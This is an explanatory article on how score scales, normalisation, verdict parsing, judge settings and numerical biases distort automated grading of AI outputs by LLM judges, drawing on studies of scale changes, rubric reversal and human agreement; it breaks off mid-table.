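# How score scales, formatting and judge settings distort automated grading of AI outputs

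## How an automated grade is produced and what can distort it

Language models write summaries, essays, advice and explanations, and most of these have no answer key. Human graders are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an answer good. Researchers therefore use other language models for much of the grading. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and a judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other models. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice loosely enough that the judge's output can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence of critique. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used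 a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

The score in a results table comes from a series of steps, several of which can change it even when the quality of the answers stays the same.

### One grade from start to finish

First, the model being tested writes an answer under its decoding settings, which control how it generates text. Temperature sets how randomly the model picks each token (a word or word fragment). A token limit caps the answer's length and may cut it off before its conclusion.

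Software then gives the judge a prompt containing the question, the answer, a rubric or criterion, the permitted grades and sometimes a reference answer. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a typical example. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a default template with slots for the question, the answer and a criterion, such as that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The judge's instructions are to reason first and end with C for correct or I for incorrect.

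The judge also generates text, so it has its own decoding settings. Inspect leaves these at the provider's defaults unless the evaluator changes them. That often means a temperature of 1.0 and no fixed random seed, so a borderline answer can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set the temperature to 0 for every judge. It limited output to 1,024 tokens by default but allowed 8,192 to 16,384 for reasoning models, which could otherwise use up the limit on reasoning before giving a score.

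Next the software extracts the verdict from the judge's response, usually by matching a pattern. Gu and colleagues warn that such rules are brittle and can fail silently. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) gives an example. Its parser looked for the word CORRECT before INCORRECT, and because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, it counted every incorrect verdict as correct. The first run, which tested a very small model on trivia questions, produced 190 correct verdicts, 10 retractions and no incorrect verdicts. The researchers noticed the error because this result was impossible, but they would have found it much harder to catch a parser that misread one verdict in twenty.

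Some verdicts cannot be parsed, and the failure rate depends on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), about 24% of one judge's free-text verdicts failed to parse, compared with roughly none of another's. A fixed output schema removed nearly all the failures. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two judges graded the same 21,600 responses and returned valid verdicts for 99.5% and 95.5% of them.

If the grades are numbers on different scales, the evaluator normalises them to a common range, usually 0 to 100:

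$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{S - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} \times 100$$

Linear rescaling to a range of 0 to 100 converts a 4 on a 1-to-5 scale to 75 and a 4 on a 0-to-5 scale to 80. The converted scores are comparable only if the judge places an answer at the same relative position on every scale. Kim and colleagues test this assumption by changing only the scale and keeping the prompt, criteria, answers and judge fixed.

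The last step is to average the grades, and the average alone doesn't show how missing grades were handled. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a missing or unusable answer from the model under test counts as zero, while an unreadable verdict from the judge is left out of the denominator. If one of four samples is graded correct, one is graded incorrect, the scoring code crashes on the third and the fourth gets an unparsable verdict, Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, based on two samples. Counting both failures as wrong would give 0.25. Leaving failures out does little harm if they occur at random, but if a judge fails mostly on long answers, the average mainly reflects the short ones. For reasons like these, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, ask evaluators to report the judge's version, date of access, settings and prompt, and how they computed the final score.

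### Pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison

In pointwise scoring, the judge gives one answer a score on a stated scale. Gu and colleagues list 1–3, 1–5 and 1–10 as common whole-number ranges, and 0–1 and 0–100 as continuous ones. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Some versions also allow ties, and some split these into "both good" and "both bad". Because judges can favour the answer that comes first, careful evaluators run each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) does.

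Pointwise scoring of ten systems takes ten scores per question, whereas comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. Gu and colleagues report that judges agree more closely with humans when they compare than when they score. However, comparison has its own weakness when the judge responds to something other than quality.

### The threshold model of a score

Whole-number scores involve a kind of rounding. Educational testers, who face the same rounding in exam marks, usually describe it with the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) derive the model and apply it to LLM judges in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*.

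An answer has quality $q$. The judge's impression of it is $q$ plus some random noise. Cut points $b_k$ divide the range of impressions into bands, and the judge reports the number of the band in which the impression falls. The score is therefore at least $k$ whenever the impression reaches $b_k$, that is, whenever the noise is at least $b_k - q$. If the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve very close to the normal one), this happens with probability

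$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(q - b_k))}$$

Here $a$ is the sharpness of the judge, and a larger $a$ means less noise. An answer exactly at a cut point has an even chance of landing on either side. The probability of scoring exactly $k$ is the probability of scoring at least $k$ minus the probability of scoring at least $k+1$. "Impression" is a modelling device, and the model can fit a judge's scores well even if no one finds such a quantity inside the network.

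Score discretisation forces a judge's graded impression into a few permitted numbers. This limits the judge's resolution, meaning how finely its scores separate answers of different quality. For example, suppose quality ranges from 0 to 10 and a judge scores from 1 to 5, with cut points at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Answer A has quality 6.1, B has 7.9 and C has 8.1. Without noise, A and B both score 4, although B is better by 1.8. C scores 5, one point more than B, although it is better by only 0.2.

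A little noise helps rank A, B and C correctly. With $a = 5$, B scores 5 about 38% of the time and C about 62% of the time, while A drops to 3 in about 38% of runs. The long-run averages for A, B and C are 3.62, 4.38 and 4.62, which puts all three in the right order. A single score, or a judge that always returns its most probable number, loses this information. Expected scores, which weight each permitted score by the probability the judge gives it, are an attempt to recover it.

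Judges also differ in where their cut points lie. If every cut point moves up by 1, the same three answers score 3, 4 and 4, so the stricter judge gives lower marks and also ties a different pair. *AGORA* (2026) fits separate cut points for each judge because a lenient judge has low ones, and a 4 from that judge can indicate a weaker answer than a 4 from a strict one. A judge's severity is how far its scores fall below or above a reference, and researchers can estimate it with models of this family. Scale compression, the avoidance of the ends of the scale, corresponds to outer cut points so far out that few answers pass them. Ceiling effects occur because all answers beyond the top cut point get the same score.

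Choi and colleagues make an important simplification: in their model, the judge's impression depends only on quality and noise. They acknowledge that the model does not explicitly capture a judge's preference for longer answers, for answers in a given position or for its own writing.

### What makes something a confound

A confound is a factor other than quality that both affects the grade and differs between the things compared. Suppose two systems give answers that all deserve 3.5 out of 5, but one writes in markdown, with headings and bullet points, and the other writes plain paragraphs. If the judge adds half a point for markdown, the systems average 4.0 and 3.5 even though their answers are equally good. Grading more questions would only measure this false gap more precisely, because averaging reduces noise but doesn't remove a constant bonus. If both systems wrote in markdown, the same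 bias would raise both averages to 4.0, so the scores would be too high but the comparison would still be correct.

The same half-point bonus distorts the results of a pairwise test more. When two answers are equally good, any bonus decides the verdict, so the markdown system would win every comparison.

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured judges' vulnerability to distractors, which they define as features that change a judge's evaluation of an answer but not the answer's standing on the criterion the judge was told to apply. They used pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and made the answer a judge had rejected more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open-weight judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise comparison and 9% under pointwise scoring.

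They also built pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, and confirmed this with automatic checks. Pointwise scores tied on 85–93% of these pairs, while pairwise verdicts tied on only 2–7%. This second experiment is stronger evidence than the one on MT-Bench, which has no independent measure of whether a rewrite left quality unchanged. Even so, pointwise scores may seem robust partly because the scale is coarse. Answers that follow every instruction should score near the top of a seven-point scale, where a distractor has little room to raise them, and a scale too coarse to register a distractor will also miss a small real improvement.

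### Three things called calibration

Papers on judges use the word "calibration" for three different things.

Calibration most often means agreement between a judge's score levels and a human reference. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026), one judge consistently scored too low, and a mapping fitted on a small set of anchor conversations brought the distribution of its scores closer to the human one. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches quantiles, so that a score at the judge's 70th percentile becomes the score at the human 70th percentile. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) fits a curve that never decreases. Such corrections can fix score levels, but they cannot reverse the order of two answers or separate tied ones. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), this kind of correction improved the levels without improving the choice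 between candidate answers.

Calibration can also mean that a judge's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a judge gives answer A an 80% chance of being the one humans prefer, humans should prefer it in about 80% of such cases. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) checks this by sorting verdicts into ten groups by predicted probability and comparing each group with human voters' choices. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) treats probabilistic calibration and alignment with human scores as separate goals, because a judge can do well on one and badly on the other.

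Lastly, people also use "calibrating a judge" to mean choosing its settings or cut-offs, such as a temperature, a pass mark, or the boundaries that *Behind Aggregate Scores* uses to sort averaged verdicts into five tiers. The evaluator chooses these cut-offs, unlike the cut points of the threshold model, which describe the judge.

From here on, we use "calibration" to mean agreement between score levels and a human reference, as when discussing judge severity. We use "probability calibration" to mean the match between probabilities and frequencies, which matters for fractional scores. We call temperatures and token limits "settings" and pass marks "cut-offs".

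### Measures of agreement

Suppose human raters give four answers scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives the same answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The judge gets the order and spacing right but scores every answer one point too low.

| Measure | What it captures | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | whether the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line | 1.00 |
| Signed mean difference | whether the judge is too high or too low on average | −1.00 |
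| Mean absolute error | the typical size of a miss, in points | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency version | the share of variation due to real differences between answers, ignoring constant offsets | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute-agreement version | the same share, with offsets counted as error | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | agreement beyond what chance would give | 0.71 |

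Correlation doesn't detect a constant offset between judge and human scores, and neither does Spearman's version, which compares only rank order. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports mean absolute error alongside correlation because a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can still correlate highly with human scores that are far from its own. The signed difference averages out to zero if a judge is two points high on half the answers and two points low on the rest, so Vaugrante and Hagendorff report it together with the absolute error and alpha.

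*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the example, the squared difference between judge and human is always 1, and the squared difference between two scores drawn at random from the eight averages 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. The correction for chance matters when scores cluster, because two raters who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. By the convention that *MÖVE* (2026) cites, an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable and one above 0.80 is good, so a judge that marks every answer a full point low on a five-point scale can still count as acceptable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) likewise objects that the agreement statistics people use to select judges do not report severity.

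Any of these measures can also compare a judge with itself on repeated runs, but this tests only repeatability. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found judges with a repeat-run alpha above 0.95 that still had a severe bias towards one position in the prompt.

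## The same answers marked on thirteen numerical scales

In November 2026 Kim and colleagues tested whether normalised scores are comparable across scales. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answer 2,284 questions from six benchmarks and then grade its own answers thirteen times, using a different scale each time. The benchmarks were MATH-500 and AIME (mathematics), GPQA Main (expert-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), Arena-Hard (difficult requests from users) and IFEval (requests with explicit constraints). They prompted the model to give each answer one number between a stated minimum and maximum, reflecting correctness, completeness and quality, but gave it no rubric explaining what each number meant.

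The researchers normalised every score to 0–100 and used the 0-to-5 scale as the reference. Across the other twelve scales, 14.2% of scores differed from the reference by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20.

### Ordinary scales and odd ones

The 14.2% figure combines scales in everyday use with scales that hardly anyone would choose. The table shows some of them separately, and its last column pools the counts for the six benchmarks.

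| Scale | Arena-Hard average | IFEval average | Scores more than 10 points from the 0-to-5 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | (reference) |
| 0 to 1 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 15.6% |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 10.7% |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 82.0 | 11.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 24.0% |

On the ordinary scales that run from 0 to 10, 50, 100 or 1,000, about 10% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the share was more than twice as high.

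The ordinary scales still differ by enough to matter. A drop from 97.4 to 93.3 on Arena-Hard would look like a real difference if it separated two models, but rounding could explain much of it. If the judge thinks an answer deserves 93%, the nearest whole number is 5 on a 0-to-5 scale, which normalises to 100, and 9 on a 0-to-10 scale, which normalises to 90. If four in ten answers went from 5 out of 5 to 9 out of 10, the average would fall by 4 points. The prompt did not forbid decimals, but the judge gave exactly 5 to 78.9% of answers on the 0-to-5 scale.

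### How a score of 7.0 became 80

To find out which feature of a scale makes scores move, Kim and colleagues tested more narrow ranges, this time using 0 to 100 as the reference. The worst was 6.2 to 7.2, where 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

The raw scores explain why. On 0 to 5 the judge's usual score was the maximum, which normalises to 100. On 6.2 to 7.2 it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of cases:

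$$\frac{7.0 - 6.2}{7.2 - 6.2} \times 100 = 80$$

The judge had given a familiar number just below the top of the scale, and normalisation turned that small gap into a loss of 20 points. On the 3.7 to 4.7 scale, its most common score was 4.6, which normalises to 90, and 59.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

The range from 6 to 7 is a good control because it is as wide as 6.2 to 7.2. The judge's most common score there was again 7.0, in 77.9% of cases. Because 7.0 is the maximum of that range, it normalises to 100 instead of the 80 it becomes on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, and only 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

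In general, a judge that stops at a number $a$ when it could have given the maximum loses

$$\frac{S_{\max} - a}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}} \times 100$$

points. This also explains why 1.3 to 2.04 stayed stable despite its strange limits. The judge gave the true maximum, 2.04, in 53.1% of cases. Its scores also clustered at 2.00, but 2.00 is so close to the top that it normalises to 0.70/0.74, or 94.6. An answer in that cluster loses only 5.4 points, and 12.1% of all scores moved by more than 10.

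An odd-looking maximum isn't enough to cause the problem, because the judge's most common score was also the maximum on the 2.11 to 2.85 and 3.33 to 4.07 scales. We don't know why the judge often gives 4.07 but stops short of 4.7.

Kim and colleagues added an instruction telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct, perfect answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and intermediate scores to partly correct ones. With this instruction, the share of MATH-500 scores on the 6.2-to-7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from the 0-to-5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. Listing the permitted scores (6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2) reduced the share to 25.4%. On Arena-Hard, the instruction reduced the share only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "perfect" is easier to apply to a mathematical answer than to advice or an essay.

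### Differences between tasks and judges

Kim and colleagues added two more benchmarks, WildBench (real user queries) and WritingBench (writing tasks), for a total of eight. In the four that cover mathematics, science and programming, where answers can be checked, an average of 11.8% of scores moved by more than 10 points. In the other four, which call for more judgment, the average was 19.9%.

The division is rough, since scores on Arena-Hard, in the judgment group, moved less (9.9%) than those on AIME (14.6%) or GPQA Main (13.4%). IFEval scores moved most (26.0%), although the benchmark's constraints are explicit. The judge also saw a reference answer whenever one existed, which may have kept the scores steadier because matching an answer to a reference is close to a yes-or-no decision.

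Seventeen models graded GPT-5-mini's answers to AIME and GPQA Main on two scales, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. It was 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 22.7% for GPT-5-mini. Stronger judges were generally more stable, but among three Qwen3 models, the smallest had the lowest share (15.7%) and the largest had the highest (21.0%).

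A judge can be unstable in this way and still tell good answers from bad ones. Llama-3.1-70B changed 94.0% of its scores by more than 10 points, yet it has about an 89% chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, counting a tie as half.

When GPT-5-mini graded eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard, their ranking also stayed the same on all six scales tested, even though the 0.74-to-1.48 scale lowered the average Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points. Most of the models were far apart, so this is weak evidence that rankings of closely matched models would stay the same. Comparing scores from different scales is a bigger danger. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini beat GPT-OSS-120B by 5.3 points when both were graded from 0 to 5 (96.4 to 91.1). If GPT-5-mini alone had been graded from 0 to 10, its lead would have been 1.1 points.

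The language of the judge's instructions also matters. When the prompt was in Korean and the English answers stayed the same, the share of Arena-Hard scores that changed on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale rose from 28.8% to 53.8%.

### What odd scales prove about ordinary ones

The unusual scales are a stress test. They show that a judge doesn't simply form an impression and convert it accurately to whatever range it is given, but they don't show how large the error is in normal use. Ordinary scales end at round numbers, which judges readily give, so the mistake that turned 7.0 into 80 cannot happen there. The experiment also mostly tests the top of the scale, because the judge gave top marks to nearly four in five answers on the 0 to 5 scale.

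Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, give better evidence about ordinary practice. Five recent models rated the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of 11,700 texts on sixteen fairly conventional scales. The scales had 3, 5, 11 or 21 points, with or without negative numbers, and allowed either whole numbers only or any value. Changing a single feature moved scores by about 10% of the range on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the scale, for example from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic". Adding a detailed rubric made almost no difference.

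Rounding explains some of this shift. If scores were evenly spread, rounding them to the nearest of three values would move them by 12.5% of the range on average. Jo and colleagues found a shift of 14.6% when they switched a 3-point scale between whole numbers and free values. With 21 values, rounding would move scores by only 1.25%, but the observed shift was 7.8%, so most of it must have another cause.

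Scales with negative numbers caused the most trouble in grading toxicity, which runs from none to a lot and has no opposite. The models appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" even on scales such as −5 to 5, where 0 is the midpoint and normalises to 50. This resembles the 7.0 problem, but on a scale that a researcher might well choose.

Random variation between runs could also explain some of the movement. Kim and colleagues report no second run on the 0-to-5 scale, so their 14.2% includes any changes that a repeat run on the same scale would have produced. There could be many of these. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study by a largely overlapping team, GPT-5-mini gave an answer the same 1-to-5 score on a second run only 73–83% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A one-point change on that scale is 25 normalised points.

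Those rates come from other benchmarks and prompts, so we can't subtract them from 14.2%. The noise was probably small on MATH-500, because only 2.0% of scores on the 0.74-to-1.48 scale differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than 10 points when the prompt included the instruction about the maximum. Noise also tends to cancel out in an average, so it is a poor explanation for the 7.5-point drop on Arena-Hard. The paper doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini's MATH-500 answers average 86.5 on the 0-to-5 scale in the main experiment but 97.8 in the comparison of eight models. That gap is larger than any difference among the thirteen scales on that benchmark.

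### Flipping the numbers and keeping their meanings

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, also from November 2026, does measure retest noise. Its scale-reversal test keeps the criteria and the answers the same but swaps the numbers, so that 1 means "excellent" and 5 means "very poor". A judge that follows the meanings should give 1 to an answer that it previously gave 5. The researchers convert the reversed score $s^r$ back with

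$$\tilde{s}^r = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^r$$

On a 1-to-5 scale this is $6 - s^r$, so a reversed score of 2 becomes a 4.

Each judge grades every answer three times: twice with the normal rubric and once with the reversed one. "Floor agreement" is the share of answers that get the same score in both normal runs. "Flip agreement" is the share that get the same score in the first normal run and the reversed run, after conversion. The difference is the disagreement that reversal adds to ordinary retest noise:

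$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

The subtraction matters because judges with similar flip agreement can differ in how consistently they repeat their own scores. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, flip agreement was 80.8% for Gemma-4-31B and 81.9% for GPT-5.4, but Gemma repeated its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 percentage points and GPT-5.4's by about 4.

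Kim and colleagues tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Reversal lowered agreement below the floor in 34 of the 35 judge-benchmark combinations, and by more than 2 points in 30 of them. The largest loss was 33 points, for Gemma-4-31B on a 1-to-10 scale. GPT-5-mini, the main judge of the thirteen-scale study, lost between 1 and 12 points.

The subtraction is only approximate, because the reversed scale may be noisier than the normal one. In a check on part of SummEval, GPT-4o-mini repeated its normal scores 90.2% of the time and its reversed scores 86.6% of the time, while the two directions agreed with each other only 65.0% of the time. Averaging the two repeat rates, instead of using the normal rate alone, lowers the estimated loss from 25.2 to 23.4 points, so most of the effect remains.

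It is less clear that the numbers themselves are responsible, because when 1 becomes "excellent", the best description also moves from the end of the rubric to the beginning, and order can matter by itself. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept every score's meaning but listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1. On BiGGen Bench, this changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores. These raw rates include retest noise. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) separated position from value by rotating each score through every position in the list, and found a significant preference for certain positions across six judges. A scale in which 1 is best is also unusual, and a judge may sometimes score in the wrong direction.

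Averaging the normal and converted reversed scores improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, compared with a single normal run. But averaging any two runs reduces noise. When Kim and colleagues compared this method with averaging two normal runs or two reversed runs, it did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 settings they examined. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the second run rather than from reversing the scale.

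### Favourite numbers and attempts to correct for them

Judges give some numbers disproportionately often on ordinary scales too. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), models rated political texts from 1 to 9, and their scores clustered on a few values. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Estimates based on human comparisons of the same texts did not cluster this way. This may be partly because some numbers are much more common than others in training text. In one large training corpus, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, and "24 percent" or "26 percent" about 1 million.

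Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared four small models before and after alignment, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. The models scored translations, among other things, from 0 to 9. After alignment, scores tended to cluster around 8, even for language pairs with very different human scores. The researchers measured clustering by kurtosis, which is high when most scores sit in a sharp peak and a few lie far from it. For English-to-German translations, human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48. The kurtosis of Gemma's scores rose from 0.27 before alignment to 128 after it, and their correlation with human scores fell from 0.33 to 0.08.

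Gemma was an extreme case. The other three models agreed with humans slightly better on this task after alignment, even though their scores clustered more. The wider spread before alignment may have come partly from models that did not understand the instructions and answered almost at random, so a wide spread does not indicate good judgment.

Sato and colleagues tried three corrections on the aligned models:

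- **Raising the temperature** spread the scores out but did not reliably improve agreement with humans.
- **Reweighting** gave less weight to scores that the judge used more often than humans did. For English-to-German translation, it cut Mistral's kurtosis from 53 to 3, but its correlation with human scores also fell, from 0.20 to 0.15. Llama's correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.38.
- **Changing the range** worked best overall. When Mistral scored grammar corrections, its correlation rose from 0.25 on 0 to 9 to 0.33 on 1 to 5. No range was best for every model and task, although *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that 0 to 5 agreed best with humans overall.

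Another correction relies on related models being biased toward the same scores. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate the coherence of summaries on four five-point scales (0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7). On the 2–6 scale, two Llama models mostly gave 4, while two Qwen models mostly gave 2. Qwen2.5-14B's rank correlation with human scores was 0.47 on the 1–5 scale and 0.31 on the 2–6 scale.

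For each score, Fujinuma then took the larger model's log-probability and subtracted a multiple of a smaller model's. If both models favour 2 regardless of the summary, the subtraction removes much of that preference but keeps the larger model's better judgment. This raised Qwen2.5-14B's correlation on the 2–6 range to 0.43, and its average over the four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44. The smaller model has to be a much weaker judge. When a 7-billion-parameter model replaced the 3-billion one, the correlation on the 1–5 range fell to 0.28, because the subtraction also removed correct judgments that the two models shared.

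In August 2026 Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026), proposed measuring favourite numbers without any answer to grade. They ask the judge for a random whole number within the scoring range, using ten different wordings, and record the average probability of each number, $P_{\text{random}}(y)$. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability, $U$. When the judge later grades an answer, they adjust its probability $P(y)$ for each score:

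$$\tilde{P}(y) \propto P(y) \left(\frac{U}{P_{\text{random}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

The strength of the correction, $\lambda$, is chosen using a set of answers with human scores. Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 picks 4 in 40% of cases and 5 in the expected 20%. When it grades an answer, it gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4. With $\lambda = 1$, the correction halves the weight of 4 to 0.3 and leaves 5 at 0.4. Rescaled to add up to 1, these weights become probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57, so 5 is now the more likely score.

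A second version puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number, because the numbers a model tends to pick can depend on the task. Across five small judges, this version raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for judging how similar two sentences are. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four improved by about 0.02 on average.

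The method barely helped when judges rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers from 0 to 4. The most common human score was 4, but four of the five judges gave 3 to most answers. The random-number test had not shown a bias towards 3, so the correction made 3 even more likely. The numbers a model overuses when picking at random are not always the ones it overuses when grading.

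## Which scale agrees best with human raters

When a judge's scores change with the scale, only a comparison with human scores can show which scale is more accurate. Two 2026 studies made this comparison and reached different conclusions. In January, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges agreed best with humans on a 0 to 5 scale and worst on a 0 to 10 scale. In October, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that fine scales, such as 0 to 100, did slightly better than seven-point scales.

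### Twelve people and six judges on three scales

In the January study, twelve graduate students and six judges scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Everyone scored every item on three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100), with fractions allowed on all of them. The students used the scales in random order, in sessions about a week or more apart. The researchers then compared the students' average score for each item with the judges' average.

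Their main measure was the absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ reflects real differences between items, $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ reflects any constant gap between humans and judges, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ covers the remaining disagreement. The coefficient was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10. Human and judge scores differed on average by 11.1% of the range on the 0-to-5 scale, 11.5% on 0 to 100 and 12.2% on 0 to 10.

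The differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. If we treat 0.853 as an ordinary correlation from 150 items, its 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.89. Comparisons between scales are more precise than this suggests, because the scales were tested on the same items, but the 0 to 5 scale's lead over the 0 to 100 scale is still too small to rely on.

The pooled figures also hide large differences between benchmarks:

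| Benchmark | Quality scored | ICC, 0 to 5 | ICC, 0 to 10 | ICC, 0 to 100 | Average gap on 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice | moral soundness of a decision | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 | 9.5% |
| ToxiGen | toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 13.0% |
| SummEval | quality of a summary | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 | 10.0% |
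| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | quality of a chatbot's answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 | 8.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale had the highest coefficient on four benchmarks, but the 0-to-100 scale was highest on STS-B and the 0-to-10 scale on MT-Bench. These two exceptions may be due to chance, since each benchmark had only 25 items. The same rough calculation puts the interval for MT-Bench's coefficient of 0.517 at about 0.15 to 0.76.

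MT-Bench has the lowest coefficient on the 0-to-5 scale but also the smallest average gap. This can happen when the answers are all about equally good, because $\sigma^2_{\text{items}}$ is then small and even modest errors make up much of the total variation. The judges came close to the human scores on MT-Bench but were poor at telling the answers apart. Pooling benchmarks with different typical scores can raise the coefficient, because it adds variation between items.

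Pooling also hid disagreement among the judges. Across all items, the reliability of their average score on the 0-to-5 scale was 0.944, close to the students' 0.957. On SummEval alone it was 0.573, compared with 0.930 for the students.

Some of the disagreements between the students and the judges would have remained on any scale. One TruthfulQA item asked who wrote a quotation. On the 0-to-5 scale, the students gave the answer an average of 3.07, and all six judges gave it 0.

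### Why 0 to 10 came last

The students' ratings may partly explain the poor result for the 0-to-10 scale. The judges agreed with each other slightly better on this scale than on the other two, while the students agreed slightly less. The drop was almost entirely among the six men, whose intraclass correlation was 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.836 on the 0-to-10 scale. The six women's correlation barely changed, at 0.933 and 0.932. With so few people in each group, one or two unusual raters could produce this pattern, so it is a weak reason to avoid the 0-to-10 scale.

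The ranking of scales also depends on the judge and the measure of agreement. The 0 to 5 scale had the highest intraclass correlation with human raters, or tied for it, for four of the six judges. The 0 to 100 scale had the smallest average gap from human scores for three judges, the 0 to 5 scale for two and the 0 to 10 scale for one.

The choice of judge affected agreement with human raters more than the choice of scale did. On the 0-to-5 scale, the agreement coefficient ranged from 0.596 for the small Mistral-7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o. Changing the scale shifted each judge's coefficient by at most 0.072.

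### One human scale and four judge scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked people to rate short sentences written by a language model. Ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment, from very negative to very positive, and fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity, both in whole numbers from 1 to 7. The researchers used each sentence's average rating as the human reference.

Ten models then rated the sentences using every combination of three prompts and four scales, which made 120 judge designs for each task. One prompt was a bare instruction, one included a few examples, and one explained each number at length. The prompts specified two decimal places on the 0-to-1 scale and whole numbers on the others. The table shows average results for each scale, converted to points on the human 1-to-7 scale. Bias is the absolute value of the average signed difference from the human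 scores, and error is the average absolute difference on individual sentences.

| Judge's scale | Sentiment bias | Toxicity bias | Sentiment error | Toxicity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
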